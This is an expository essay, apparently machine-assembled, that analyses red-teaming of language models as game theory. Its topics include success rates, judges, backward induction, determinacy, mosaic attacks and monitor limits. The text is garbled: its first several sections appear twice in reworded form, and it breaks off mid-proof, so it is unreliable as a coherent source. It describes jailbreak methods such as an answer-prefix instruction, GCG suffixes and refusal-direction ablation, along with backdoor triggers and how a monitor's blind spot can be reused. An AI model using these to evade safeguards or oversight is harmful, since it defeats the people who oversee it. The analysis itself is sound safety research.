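# Can adversarial testers always find a model's failures? Winning strategies in red-teaming games

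## What is a red-teaming game, and what counts as winning it?

In AI, red teaming is the deliberate search for inputs or conversations that make a model fail. The tester is the person or program that searches. The developer trains the model and fixes reported failures. The name comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recounts that the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in 1812 in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. The RAND Corporation used the same colours in its Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to test the security of classified computer systems. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the term spread to language models.

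Testers of language models usually find failures. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies leading models, covers models released up to October 2025 and records vulnerabilities in every system AISI tested. This raises the question of whether a tester can have a method that cannot fail. We can treat the search as a game because the two sides want opposite things, and game theory defines a guaranteed win exactly. But people use "red teaming" for at least three different games, and a tester who is sure to win one may be sure to lose another.

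### Prompts, judges and success rates

A tester sends a language model some text, called the prompt, and the model returns text, called the reply. The transcript is the sequence of messages exchanged so far. Developers train most public models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a manipulation that gets the model to comply anyway. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a jailbreak as a transformation that turns a request the model should refuse into a new prompt, for instance by adding an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's".

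A judge, which may be a person, a written rule or a second model, then decides whether the reply is a failure. The criteria can be quite specific. *CART* (2026), a red-teaming system built from language models, instructs its automated judge to count a reply as a failure if the model discloses non-public facts about its own identity or confidently invents them.

The usual summary of such an exercise is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as successes. What counts as one attempt varies, so two rates may not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods on the same model, with success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. The experimenters drew 392 replies to each request for the first method and gave the judge the most promising one, but drew only one reply for the second. The first rate is therefore close to the chance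 of winning a game with 392 tries, while the second is the chance of success on one try. Even a request with a 1 per cent chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98 per cent of the time.

A red-teaming game needs a fixed rule for what counts as a failure. The failure set is all the prompts that fail under this rule, if one reply is enough to judge, or all the transcripts that fail, if judging takes a conversation. The budget is the most queries, rounds, hours or dollars the tester may use. A strategy specifies a player's next move after every possible history of play. *Uniform Unfolding and Analytic Measurability*, a work in set theory, defines a strategy as a function from the moves played so far to the next move, and calls it winning if it guarantees that its user wins. The same definition applies to games that never end.

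A winning strategy must guarantee a win against every model the tester might face, so a tester who breaks nineteen models out of twenty has an excellent method but not a winning strategy. Randomness makes a guarantee even harder, because language models usually sample their replies, and a model may fail on a prompt today and pass on the same prompt tomorrow. With the 392 tries, there is still a chance of about 2 per cent that the tester finds no failure, and no finite number of tries brings it to zero. Against a model of this kind, a tester can at most guarantee winning with some stated probability.

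### Three games

In the simplest game, the tester queries a model whose weights are fixed and wins by finding an input in the failure set within the budget. There is no opponent in the ordinary sense, because nothing adapts to the tester's plan. The obstacle is that testers do not know which of the possible models they are querying. Much testing before release has roughly this form.

A second game gives the model's side a choice. In *MAGIC* (2026), a method for training models to be safer, an attacker picks a prompt and a defender sees it before picking a reply. The defender's strategy is a rule for replying to each possible prompt, and a reply is unsafe if the defender's reward for it falls below zero. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) sets up a similar contest, in which the attacker tries to lower the score that the defender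 tries to raise. The tester can force a win only if some prompt leaves the defender without a safe reply. If a refusal always counts as safe, there is no such prompt, and the defender can win by refusing everything. Researchers studying this game mostly look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. But training reaches an equilibrium at best. Once it stops, testers are again querying a fixed model, which may fall well short of the ideal defender.

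In the third game, the developer also plays, by repairing the model between rounds. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that when testing reveals unsafe behaviour, the developer can correct it or decide to halt training and deployment. A single failure then no longer ends the game, so winning needs a new definition. One reasonable choice is that the tester wins by finding a new failure in every round, and the developer wins if, in some round, there are no failures left to find. Repairs can also introduce new problems, which is why Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to verify that a fix has not done so.

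Some training schemes fall between the second game and the third. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), an attacker model and a defender model train against each other continuously, so discovery and repair happen at the same time instead of in separate rounds.

### One failing prompt in eight

Suppose a model accepts only eight prompts and fails on exactly one of them. It always gives the same reply to the same prompt, and the judge makes no mistakes. The tester knows all this but does not know which prompt the model fails on.

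With eight queries the tester tries every prompt in turn and wins, wherever the failure is. That is a winning strategy.

With five queries, the tester has no winning strategy. Choosing each query in light of earlier answers doesn't help, because until the failure appears, every answer is the same ("no failure here") and only rules out the prompt just tried. Any adaptive plan therefore amounts to a fixed list of five prompts, and an opponent who knows the list can put the failure on one of the other three. A tester with seven queries has no winning strategy either, because the opponent can put the failure on the eighth prompt. After seven passes, the tester can deduce that the eighth prompt fails, but only because we promised that one of the eight does. Without that promise, the model might have no failures.

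Five queries don't guarantee that the tester finds the failure, but they can give a better than even chance. A tester who picks five of the eight prompts at random finds it with probability 5/8, or 62.5 per cent, wherever the opponent has put it. If the opponent places the failure at random, no five-query strategy can do better.

The opponent doesn't need to see the list in advance, either. It can answer "no failure" five times and only then choose one of the remaining prompts as the bad one, and the tester would see exactly the same transcript. I suspect people confuse the first two games because worst-case reasoning about a fixed model looks just like play against an evasive opponent.

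## What is a red-teaming game, and what counts as winning it?

In AI, red teaming is the search for inputs or conversations that make a model fail. The tester is the person or program that searches, and the developer trains the model and repairs it after someone reports a failure. The name comes from war games. As Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in 1812 in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. The RAND Corporation used red for the Soviet Union in its Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to assess the security of classified computer systems. The term spread to language models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

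Testers of language models usually find failures. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies leading models, covers models released up to October 2025 and records vulnerabilities in every system AISI tested. This raises the question of whether a tester can have a method that always works. Since the two sides want opposite things, we can treat the search as a game, and game theory defines exactly what a guaranteed win is. But people use "red teaming" for at least three different games, and a tester who is sure to win one of them may be sure to lose another.

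### Prompts, judges and success rates

A tester sends a language model a text message, called the prompt, and the model returns a text answer, called the reply. The transcript is the sequence of messages exchanged so far. Developers train most public models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a manipulation that gets the model to comply anyway. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a jailbreak as a transformation that turns a request the model should refuse into a new prompt, for instance by adding an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's".

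A judge then decides whether the reply is a failure. The judge may be a person, a written rule or a second model, and the criteria can be quite specific. For example, *CART* (2026), a red-teaming system for language models, instructs its automated judge to count it as a failure if a model discloses non-public facts about its own identity or confidently invents them.

The usual summary of such an exercise is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as successes. This rate depends heavily on what counts as one attempt, which varies. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods on the same model, with success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. For the first method, the experimenters drew 392 replies to each request and gave the judge the most promising one. For the second, they drew a single reply. The first rate is therefore close to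 the chance of winning a game with 392 tries, while the second is the chance of success on one try. Even a request with a 1 per cent chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98 per cent of the time.

A red-teaming game needs a rule for what counts as a failure. The failure set contains every failing prompt if the rule applies to single replies, or every failing transcript if it applies to whole conversations. The budget is the largest number of queries, rounds, hours or dollars that the tester may spend. A strategy is a complete plan that fixes a player's next move after every possible history of play. *Uniform Unfolding and Analytic Measurability*, a work in set theory, defines a strategy as a function from the moves so far to the next move, and calls it winning if it guarantees that its user wins. The same definition applies to games that never end.

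A winning strategy must guarantee a win, so a tester who breaks nineteen models out of twenty has an excellent method but not a winning strategy. Randomness makes a guarantee harder, because language models usually sample their replies and may fail on a prompt today but pass on it tomorrow. The 392 tries in the example still have about a 2 per cent chance of finding no failure, and no finite number of tries brings that chance to zero. Against such a model, a tester can at most guarantee winning with some stated probability.

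### Three games

In the simplest game, the tester queries a model whose weights are fixed and wins by finding an input in the failure set within the budget. The difficulty comes from not knowing where this particular model fails, rather than from an opponent who plans against the tester.

In a second game, the model's side also makes a choice. In *MAGIC* (2026), a method for training safer models, an attacker picks a prompt, and a defender sees it and picks a reply. The defender's strategy is a rule for replying to each possible prompt, and a reply is unsafe if the defender's reward for it is below zero. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) sets up a similar contest, in which the attacker tries to lower the score that the defender tries to raise. The attacker can force a win only if some prompt leaves the defender without a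 safe reply. If refusals always count as safe, no such prompt exists, and the defender can win by refusing everything. Researchers studying this game look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. But training reaches an equilibrium at best, and once it stops, testers are again querying a fixed model, which may be much worse than the ideal defender.

In the third game, the developer also plays, by repairing the model between rounds. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that when testing finds unsafe behaviour, the developer can correct it or halt training and deployment. A single failure then no longer ends the game, so winning needs a new definition. We could reasonably say that the tester wins by finding a new failure in every round, and the developer wins if there are no failures left to find in some round.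 Repairs can also introduce new problems, so Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to verify that a fix has not done so.

Some training schemes fall between the second game and the third. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), the defender trains continuously against an attacker that adapts to it, so finding and fixing failures happen together rather than in separate rounds.

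### One failing prompt in eight

Suppose a model accepts only eight prompts and fails on exactly one. It always gives the same reply to the same prompt, and the judge makes no mistakes. The tester knows all this but not which prompt the model fails on.

With eight queries the tester tries every prompt in turn and wins, wherever the failure is. That is a winning strategy.

With five queries, the tester has no winning strategy. Choosing each query in light of earlier answers doesn't help, because every answer is the same until the failure appears, and the tester learns only which prompts to cross off. Any adaptive plan therefore amounts to a fixed list of five prompts, and an opponent who knows the list can put the failure on one of the other three. A tester with seven queries has no winning strategy for the same reason. After seven passes, the tester can deduce that the eighth prompt must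 fail, but only by assuming that one of the eight does. Without that assumption, the model might have no failures at all.

With five queries, the tester has a better than even chance of finding the failure, but no guarantee. A tester who picks five of the eight prompts at random finds it with probability 5/8, or 62.5 per cent, wherever the opponent has put it. If the opponent places the failure at random, no five-query tester can do better.

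The opponent doesn't need to see the list in advance, either. It can answer "no failure" five times and then choose one of the remaining prompts as the bad one, and the tester would see the same transcript. Worst-case reasoning about a fixed model thus looks like play against an evasive opponent, which may be why people confuse the two games. But the fixed model has to fail on some prompt, whereas a defender who can choose any reply can answer all eight prompts safely, so that even eight queries find no failure. If the developer can make repairs, the tester's eight queries win the first round, and later rounds depend on whether the repair breaks another prompt.

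### Every model has an attack, or one attack beats every model

Two sentences that sound alike come apart in this example:

- For every model there is an attack that beats it.
- There is one strategy that beats every model.

There are eight possible models here, one for each position of the failure. Each can be beaten with one query, its own failing prompt, so "for every model there is an attack" is true with a budget of one. A single strategy that beats all eight needs a budget of eight, because the tester does not know which model it faces. If such a strategy exists, then every model has an attack, but the reverse does not hold.

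With unlimited queries, a tester can always find a failure in a model that has at least one and always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Prompts are finite strings of symbols, so the tester can try them in order of length and will eventually reach one that makes the model fail. The same strategy works against every such model. In practice, testers have a limited number of queries. A vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces gives about 10<sup>47</sup> prompts of just ten pieces, and the interesting results on query bounds concern what a tester can do with far fewer queries.

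The word "universal" can be misread in the same way. AISI reports finding universal jailbreaks, meaning techniques that work across a range of harmful request categories, in every system it tested. Each system had at least one such technique, but this doesn't show whether any single technique works on all of them. AISI also found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, so a tester with a fixed number of hours might well have broken one and given up on the other.

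### Four claims in one

Someone who says that testers can break a model may be making any of these claims:

1. A failure exists: the model's weights can produce the failing output.
2. Some input reaches it: a prompt or conversation open to the tester draws that output out.
3. A tester can find such an input within the budget.
4. The judge recognises the failure when it appears.

An experiment in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can have many more failures than an attack finds. The researchers tested two attacks on two open-weight models, using 520 harmful requests. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt, while refusal-direction ablation edits the model's internal workings to suppress refusal. By a human annotator's count, GCG succeeded on 4.2 per cent of requests for one model and 5.0 per cent for the other.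 Ablation's success rate was at least 58 percentage points higher than GCG's under each of the eight judges they tried. The experiment doesn't show whether a better prompt could have produced the failures that GCG missed.

A tester may also be unable to find a failure that some input would reach. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the possibility of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody plants in a model and that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing it. The person who planted it could type it in and cause the failure, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger has little hope of finding it. They also cite ChatGPT, which went through several months of detailed evaluation before its release. Users, who in effect had a much larger budget than the testers, got round its safeguards within a day.

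Judges differ in which failures they recognize. Wan and colleagues gave the same 1,040 GCG replies to all eight judges and got success rates from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent. The judges agreed on 928 replies, but the 112 they split on included 39 of the 48 that the study's only annotator counted as real successes. The disagreement was therefore concentrated among the failures, though the paper does not treat the annotator's labels as the truth. One model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, and two others took it for parody.

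Judge error can even produce wins against a faultless model. Chouldechova and colleagues write α for the true probability that an attack succeeds, TPR for the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR for the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The expected success rate on single tries is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If the model never fails (α = 0), the judge still flags replies at its false positive rate (FPR). A judge that wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless replies will report a failure about once in fifty queries. A winning strategy against such a judge may do no more than collect its mistakes.

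### Is the term too loose for guarantees?

Critics have long complained that "red teaming" is too vague to support any assurance. The 2023 US executive order on AI defined the practice as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues object that this definition leaves open which flaws count, who should look for them and with what resources. Official definitions also differ on who the tester is. The order described testers as often working with developers, whereas *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines the activity as third-party evaluation.

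The newest evidence gives more reason to doubt that "red-teaming" has one clear meaning. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, and some instructions never stated what would count as harmful. The researchers then ran 22,500 attacks on five models, changing only the instructions and keeping the attacking model and its search method the same. Success rates changed with the wording. For example, instructions that defined harm were associated with lower rates.

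These criticisms of the practice are fair. Saying that a developer red-teamed a model guarantees nothing, because it doesn't specify a game. Kaur (2026) similarly argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured rate of harm depends on the model, the procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling, and that changing any of the last four can change the rate while the model stays the same. Specifying the permitted prompts, the judge, the budget and the order of moves makes it a mathematical question whether the tester has a winning strategy, as it was with the eight prompts. But mathematics cannot supply a judge whose rule matches the harm that people care about, and researchers often don't either. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

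## If a failure must show itself within a finite conversation, which side can force the result?

In the eight-prompt example, the failure had a fixed place and the tester only had to look for it. Here, the model's side sees the whole transcript and can choose any reply. The tester sends the first message, the two sides alternate, and the tester wins if a failure ever appears. In any such game, either the tester can force a failure whatever the model's side replies, or the model's side has a way of replying that never fails. The reason is easiest to see in a conversation of fixed length.

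### Working backwards from the last reply

A bank's assistant holds a sixteen-digit card number, and a conversation lasts two rounds. In each round the tester asks for either the first twelve digits or the last four, and the assistant gives them or refuses. The bank wants customers to be able to check the last four digits, so the judge counts refusing them as a failure. Giving out all sixteen digits over the two rounds is also a failure. Anything else passes, so the assistant may refuse the first twelve digits.

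Backward induction works from the end of a game to the beginning. Suppose the assistant gave the first twelve digits in round one. It has not failed yet, but the tester can now force a failure by asking for the last four, because giving them completes the number and refusing them breaks the bank's rule. If the assistant instead refused the first twelve digits, or gave the last four, it has a safe reply to either request in round two.

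In round one, the assistant can refuse a request for the first twelve digits and grant a request for the last four. Both replies lead to positions from which the tester cannot force a failure, so the tester cannot force one from the start. The assistant's winning strategy is to give the last four digits whenever the tester asks for them and never to give the first twelve.

A small change to the rule reverses the result. Suppose a strict judge also counts the assistant's refusal of the first twelve digits as a failure.

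| What happened in round one | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant gave the first twelve | Tester can force a failure | Tester can force a failure |
| Assistant refused the first twelve | Tester cannot force a failure | Assistant has already failed |
| Assistant gave the last four | Tester cannot force a failure | Tester can force a failure |
| Assistant refused the last four | Assistant has already failed | Assistant has already failed |

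With the strict judge, every reply the model can give in round one loses, and the tester wins by asking for one part of the number, then the other.

The same procedure works for any conversation with a maximum length and finitely many possible messages. It first marks every finished transcript that contains a failure, then works backwards. It marks a position where the tester moves next if at least one message leads to a marked position, and a position where the model's side replies next if every reply leads to one. If the starting position is marked, the tester wins by always moving to marked positions. Otherwise, the model's side wins by always moving to unmarked ones.

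Textbooks often credit this result to a paper on chess that Ernst Zermelo published in 1913. MacTutor's *Mathematics and Chess* lists his assumptions as two players with opposed interests, no chance, and finitely many positions. But Schwalbe and Walker show in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* that most modern versions of "Zermelo's theorem" only partly match what he did. According to the American Mathematical Society's *Looking ahead*, Dénes König found flaws in Zermelo's argument and fixed some, and László Kalmár fixed the rest. They also extended the result to all games that must end after finitely many moves, though without giving a practical way to tell who wins.

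Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, apply backward induction to jailbreak conversations. They treat the conversation as a Stackelberg game. In each round the model, as leader, commits to a move, and the attacker, as follower, sees it before responding. A jailbreak is worth +1 to the attacker and −1 to the model, and every other ending is worth 0 to both. The value of a position is what each side gets if both play as well as possible from there.

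In one example, an attacker wraps a harmful request in role-play, and the model can comply, refuse or redirect the attacker to something safer. Redirecting avoids a failure now but gives the attacker material for a follow-up question, which may succeed. It is not strictly a losing move, because the model can still refuse the follow-up, so redirecting is dangerous only if the model might fail to refuse.

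Nobody can mark the whole tree for a real language model, and Han and Zhu call the full solution intractable. They instead use a local condition, which requires that the model block the current prompt and that the attacker's average chance of success with nearby prompts be at most some small number ε. Their defence simulates attacks and blocks any prompt that is very similar to one that worked. Against their stronger search method, it reduced the average number of jailbreaks of the model DeepSeek-V3 from 79.0 to 39.4 per run of 200 rounds, which is a real improvement but still far from a strategy that never fails. Even a very low average chance of success wouldn't be a guarantee, since an average of 1 per cent over a thousand nearby prompts could mean that ten of them always work.

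### Conversations with no fixed end

If a conversation has no maximum length, there is no last reply to work backwards from. We can instead imagine that it goes on forever and that the tester wins if a failure ever appears. This winning condition is open, meaning that whenever the tester wins, some finite opening part of the transcript already guarantees the win. For example, if the model fails in its fortieth reply, the tester has won regardless of what the model writes afterwards.

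Many other conditions are not open. One is "the model fails infinitely often", because no finite number of failures settles it. The tester also can never be sure of having won if the judge forgives any failure that the model later corrects, however much later, because the correction might still come.

The University of Hamburg's game theory course *Unbeatable Strategies* distinguishes infinite games from games that must be decided at some finite stage but have no limit on the number of moves. An endless red-teaming conversation is an infinite game because only the tester's win must appear after finitely many moves. The model's side wins if the model never fails, which no finite transcript can establish.

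David Gale and F. M. Stewart proved in 1953 that every two-player game with an open winning condition is determined, meaning that one player has a winning strategy, provided that both players see all the moves and nothing is left to chance. Kraizberg notes in *Winning Criteria for Open Games* (2026) that this holds even if the players have infinitely many possible moves at each turn.

To sketch the proof, suppose the tester has no winning strategy from the start. Then, whatever the tester's first message, the model's side has at least one reply after which the tester still has no winning strategy. Otherwise, some first message would leave the tester with a winning strategy after every possible reply. The tester could send that message, wait for the reply and follow the winning strategy for the resulting position. That plan would be a winning strategy from the start, contradicting the assumption.

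So the model's side chooses a reply that leaves the tester without a winning strategy, and does the same in every later round. No failure ever appears, because the tester has already won once a transcript contains one, and the model's side never enters such a position. This last step requires the condition to be open. If the tester could win without any particular round settling the game, the model's side might avoid a lost position in every round and still lose the endless game. Donald Martin proved in 1975 that games remain determined for a much larger class of conditions, the Borel sets, which includes "the model fails infinitely often", but his proof is far harder.

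Determinacy is useful because it means that if one side has no winning strategy, the other side must have one. Hanneke and Wang (2026) use this in *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* to study a game in which an adversary tries to make a learner's predictions go wrong. When the adversary has no winning strategy, they build a prediction method from the learner's winning strategy. In red teaming, a proof that no attack strategy beats every possible way of replying would likewise show that a perfectly safe way of replying exists, but not how to train a model to reply that way.

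The theorem also doesn't identify the winner. Kraizberg points out that no general test for which side wins was known even for open games, and proves some partial ones. For the simplest, suppose each side has r possible messages at every turn, and give each failing position a weight of 1/r<sup>k</sup>, where k is the number of replies the model has made by then. If the weights add up to less than 1, the model's side has a winning strategy.

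To see why, suppose the model's side chooses its replies at random. A winning strategy for the tester beats every sequence of replies, so it also beats random ones with probability 1. The tester's chance of reaching any particular failing position is at most 1/r<sup>k</sup>, so the weights must add up to at least 1. For example, if there are ten possible replies at each turn and every failure takes exactly three rounds, there must be at least 1,000 failing transcripts for the tester to have a winning strategy.

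But having enough failures doesn't guarantee the tester a win, because the failures also have to be in the right places. With the lenient judge, the bank's assistant can fail in round one in one way (weight 1/2) and for the first time in round two in five ways (weight 1/4 each). The total is 1.75, yet the assistant has a winning strategy. In the Banach–Mazur game, where a player can add a whole block of messages in one move, the size of the failure set is much more closely linked to who wins.

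### From a winning strategy to a budget

Even in an endless game, if the model's side has finitely many legal replies at each turn, the tester's winning strategy succeeds within some fixed number of rounds. Kraizberg uses topological compactness to prove this for games in which both sides have finitely many moves. König's lemma gives a more concrete argument.

Suppose the tester follows a winning strategy. The possible conversations form a tree, with each branch ending at its first failure. The strategy fixes the tester's messages, so the tree branches only at the model's replies, and the model has finitely many possible replies each time. By König's lemma, if this tree were infinite, it would contain an endless branch. That branch would be a conversation in which the tester follows the winning strategy and no failure ever appears, which is impossible. The tree is therefore finite, and the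 tester can always force a failure within the number of turns in its longest branch.

A smaller budget of rounds may not be enough for the tester to win. With the strict judge, the tester can force a failure in two rounds but not in one, because in a single round the assistant can safely give whichever digits the tester asks for.

If replies can be of any length, there may be no fixed budget of rounds within which the tester can always win. Suppose the model's first reply must be a list of excuses. It can use each excuse once to decline a request, and it fails when it runs out. The tester is certain to win by continuing to make requests, but cannot say in advance how many rounds that will take, because the model's side writes the list after the tester has set the budget. If the budget is a million rounds, the list can contain a million excuses.

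Public models have a maximum reply length, so in practice the number of possible replies is finite, though far larger than the number of ten-piece prompts counted earlier. König's lemma doesn't give the size of the guaranteed budget of rounds, which could far exceed the length of any conversation the model can hold.

### Models that do not choose their best reply

Gale and Stewart's theorem is about players who can choose the best move at every turn, but a deployed model has fixed weights and doesn't do this. That limitation can only help the tester, because a winning strategy beats every possible sequence of replies, including the model's. If the tester has no winning strategy, a perfectly safe way of replying exists, but the deployed model may not have learned it. For example, an assistant that gives the first twelve digits to anyone who asks will lose to a good tester even under the lenient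 judge.

A tester without a winning strategy has to find where this particular model goes wrong, and so faces the search problem of the eight prompts again.

Randomness can also make the model lose a game that its side should win. Suppose the game again has the lenient judge, but no limit on rounds. The assistant always gives the last four digits, as it should, but refuses the first twelve only 99 per cent of the time, independently at each request. The tester keeps asking for the first twelve until the assistant reveals them, then asks for the last four. The tester wins with probability 1, although, as with the 392 tries, this is not a winning strategy in the strict sense.

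### Defenders who see only part of the traffic

The theorem also assumes that both sides see every move. If they don't, there may be no winning strategy for either side. Suppose a tester hides something harmful in one of two messages and the defender can inspect only one of them. Any fixed choice by either side loses to one of the opponent's two choices, but each side can secure a success rate of one half by tossing a coin. A strategy that chooses at random among plans is called mixed. By the minimax theorem, every finite zero-sum game has a value in mixed strategies, which is a result that each side can secure on average.

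*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses this theorem to study mosaic attacks, in which an attacker splits a harmful request into parts that look innocent individually. In the paper's game, the attacker and the defender exchange a fixed number of messages. The defender cannot see the attacker's harmful aim, and users with harmless aims may send some of the same messages. A judge assesses the whole transcript, and the defender scores −1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The game's value therefore lies between −1 and 0, and a value of −0.3 would mean that the best defender fails 30 per cent of the time against the best attacker.

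If a conversation made up entirely of refusals is never harmful, the defender can refuse everything, so the value is exactly 0 however little the defender sees. A defender with limited observation must therefore either give up its usefulness to honest users or accept some failures.

To illustrate the argument, suppose a new rule lets the bank's assistant give a card's digits only to the card's owner. One caller says in the first message that the card belongs to somebody else, and a second says that it is their own. Both then send the same messages, and in the tenth they ask for the last four digits. A defender who sees only the current message must treat the two callers alike. Let p be the probability that it gives the digits. It then fails against the first caller with probability at least p, so a defender who never fails must have p = 0 and must also refuse the second caller the digits.

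Seeing more messages doesn't solve the problem if the number is fixed. A defender who sees the last nine of ten messages still misses the first, which is the one it needs. La Malfa and colleagues prove that the same construction defeats a defender with any window shorter than the conversation. The window in their proof contains only the attacker's messages, because a defender who could also see its own earlier replies could use them to record what it had seen. The problem probably gets worse if one person uses several accounts and the provider checks each separately, since the message the defender needs may then be in a conversation it never sees.

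The defender needs a running record of whatever matters for safety, which La Malfa and colleagues call a watchman. Under their assumptions, a defender with an exact record can avoid every failure and remain useful by refusing when a reply could lead to harm and answering otherwise. The main assumptions are that refusing throughout a conversation is harmless and that the replies honest users need are safe to give.

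The record may need many states. If harm requires all of m fragments, the record must distinguish every possible set of fragments seen so far, because a later message could complete one set and not another. That makes 2<sup>m</sup> states, or about a million for twenty fragments, but the defender needs only twenty bits to store the current state, one for each fragment.

Recognising a harmful combination can take much more work. Suppose the defender has stored N items and can ask an oracle whether a given subset, together with the new message, completes something harmful. If harmful combinations follow no pattern, the defender may have to ask about all 2<sup>N</sup> subsets to be certain, just as the tester with eight prompts had to try them all. Even a randomised method that may be wrong a third of the time needs at least a third as many questions on average in the worst case. But if adding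 an item never makes a harmful combination harmless, one question about the full set is enough. Learning an extra fact rarely makes someone less able to do harm, so I think real information hazards are closer to this second case and the exponential bound shouldn't worry defenders too much.

Even with an imperfect record, a defender that mistakes a dangerous position for a safe one with probability at most δ fails in a conversation of N turns with probability at most Nδ. With ten turns and δ = 1 per cent, that is at most 10 per cent. However, δ must hold at every position, not just on average. A monitor could score 99.9 per cent on a test set and still miss one kind of conversation every time, and an attacker who discovers that kind can use it repeatedly.

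La Malfa and colleagues also trained defenders against mosaic attackers, and here too safety had a drawback, because the defenders refused more harmless prompts. On WildJailbreak, a benchmark with harmful and harmless prompts, training Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reduced an untrained attacker's success rate from 15.4 to 7.3 per cent, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.4 to 6.7 per cent. The trade-off was worse for Gemma4-26B-A4B, where the attacker's success rate fell only from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.1 to 10.6 per cent.

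## How large must the set of failures be for a tester to win an endless game?

In the Banach–Mazur game, the size of the failure set decides who wins, provided that we measure size in the right way. This differs from games in which each side writes its own messages, where the number of failures doesn't decide the winner, as we saw with the bank's assistant. Two players build an infinite transcript by taking turns to append a nonempty finite string of text. The tester wins if the finished transcript lies in the failure set. Otherwise the opponent, who stands in for the model's side, wins. Either player may write anything, including the text that makes the transcript a failure, so it's doubtful that the game represents a real conversation well.

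Stanisław Mazur proposed the game in the 1930s as problem 43 of the Scottish Book, a record of problems from a café in Lwów. *On Effective Banach-Mazur Games and an application to the Poincaré Recurrence Theorem* (Koul and Nandakumar, 2026) recounts that Mazur proved one half of the main theorem and Stefan Banach proved the other. *The Banach-Mazur-Schmidt game and the Banach-Mazur-McMullen game* (2015) describes the game as arguably the prototype of all infinite mathematical games. Mathematicians usually state it in terms of shrinking open sets. In the text version, a finite string stands for the set of all infinite transcripts that begin with it, and each new move shrinks that set. Two symbols, 0 and 1, are enough for most of the examples.

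### Small and large sets of transcripts

A set of transcripts is nowhere dense if every finite text can be extended to a finite text that no transcript in the set begins with. The set of transcripts that contain no 1 is nowhere dense, because a player can always append a 1. A set containing a single transcript is also nowhere dense, because a player can always append a symbol that differs from the next one in that transcript.

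A set is meagre if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets (we can list them as a first, a second and so on). For example, the transcripts with only finitely many 1s form a meagre set. For each n, the transcripts with no 1 after position n form a nowhere dense set, and the union of these sets is the whole set. No finite text rules this set out, since the rest of the transcript could always be zeros. A meagre set can therefore stay reachable at every stage of the game even though it counts as small.

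A set is comeagre if its complement is meagre. The transcripts with infinitely many 1s form a comeagre set, because those with only finitely many 1s form a meagre set. Many sets are neither meagre nor comeagre. For example, the set of transcripts that begin with 0 is not meagre, and it is not comeagre either, because its complement, the set of transcripts that begin with 1, is not meagre.

This notion of size would be useless if the set of all transcripts were itself meagre. The Baire category theorem rules that out, and *On winning strategies for Banach-Mazur games* (Srivastava, 2015) gives the standard proof. Given any countable list of nowhere dense sets of transcripts, we start with any text and add a continuation that keeps the transcript out of the first set, however it is extended. We then do the same for the second set, and so on forever. The resulting transcript lies in none of the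 sets, so the list does not cover all transcripts.

### Who wins from each seat

Sources differ on who moves first and which player aims at the set, so correct statements of the theorem can seem to contradict each other. *Uniform Unfolding and Analytic Measurability* has the first player aim at the set, while *Typical Lipschitz mappings are typically non-differentiable* (2021) has the second. Brihaye and Menet (2013), in *Simple strategies for Banach-Mazur games and fairly correct systems*, also choose the second player and explain that winning then corresponds to large sets. Here the tester always aims at the failure set, and moves second unless the text says otherwise.

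A tester who moves second has a winning strategy exactly when the failure set is comeagre.

Suppose first that the set of failures is comeagre. The safe transcripts then form a union of nowhere dense sets N<sub>1</sub>, N<sub>2</sub>, N<sub>3</sub> and so on. On turn k, the tester appends a continuation that keeps the transcript out of N<sub>k</sub>, whatever the opponent writes later. The finished transcript lies in none of these sets, so it is a failure.

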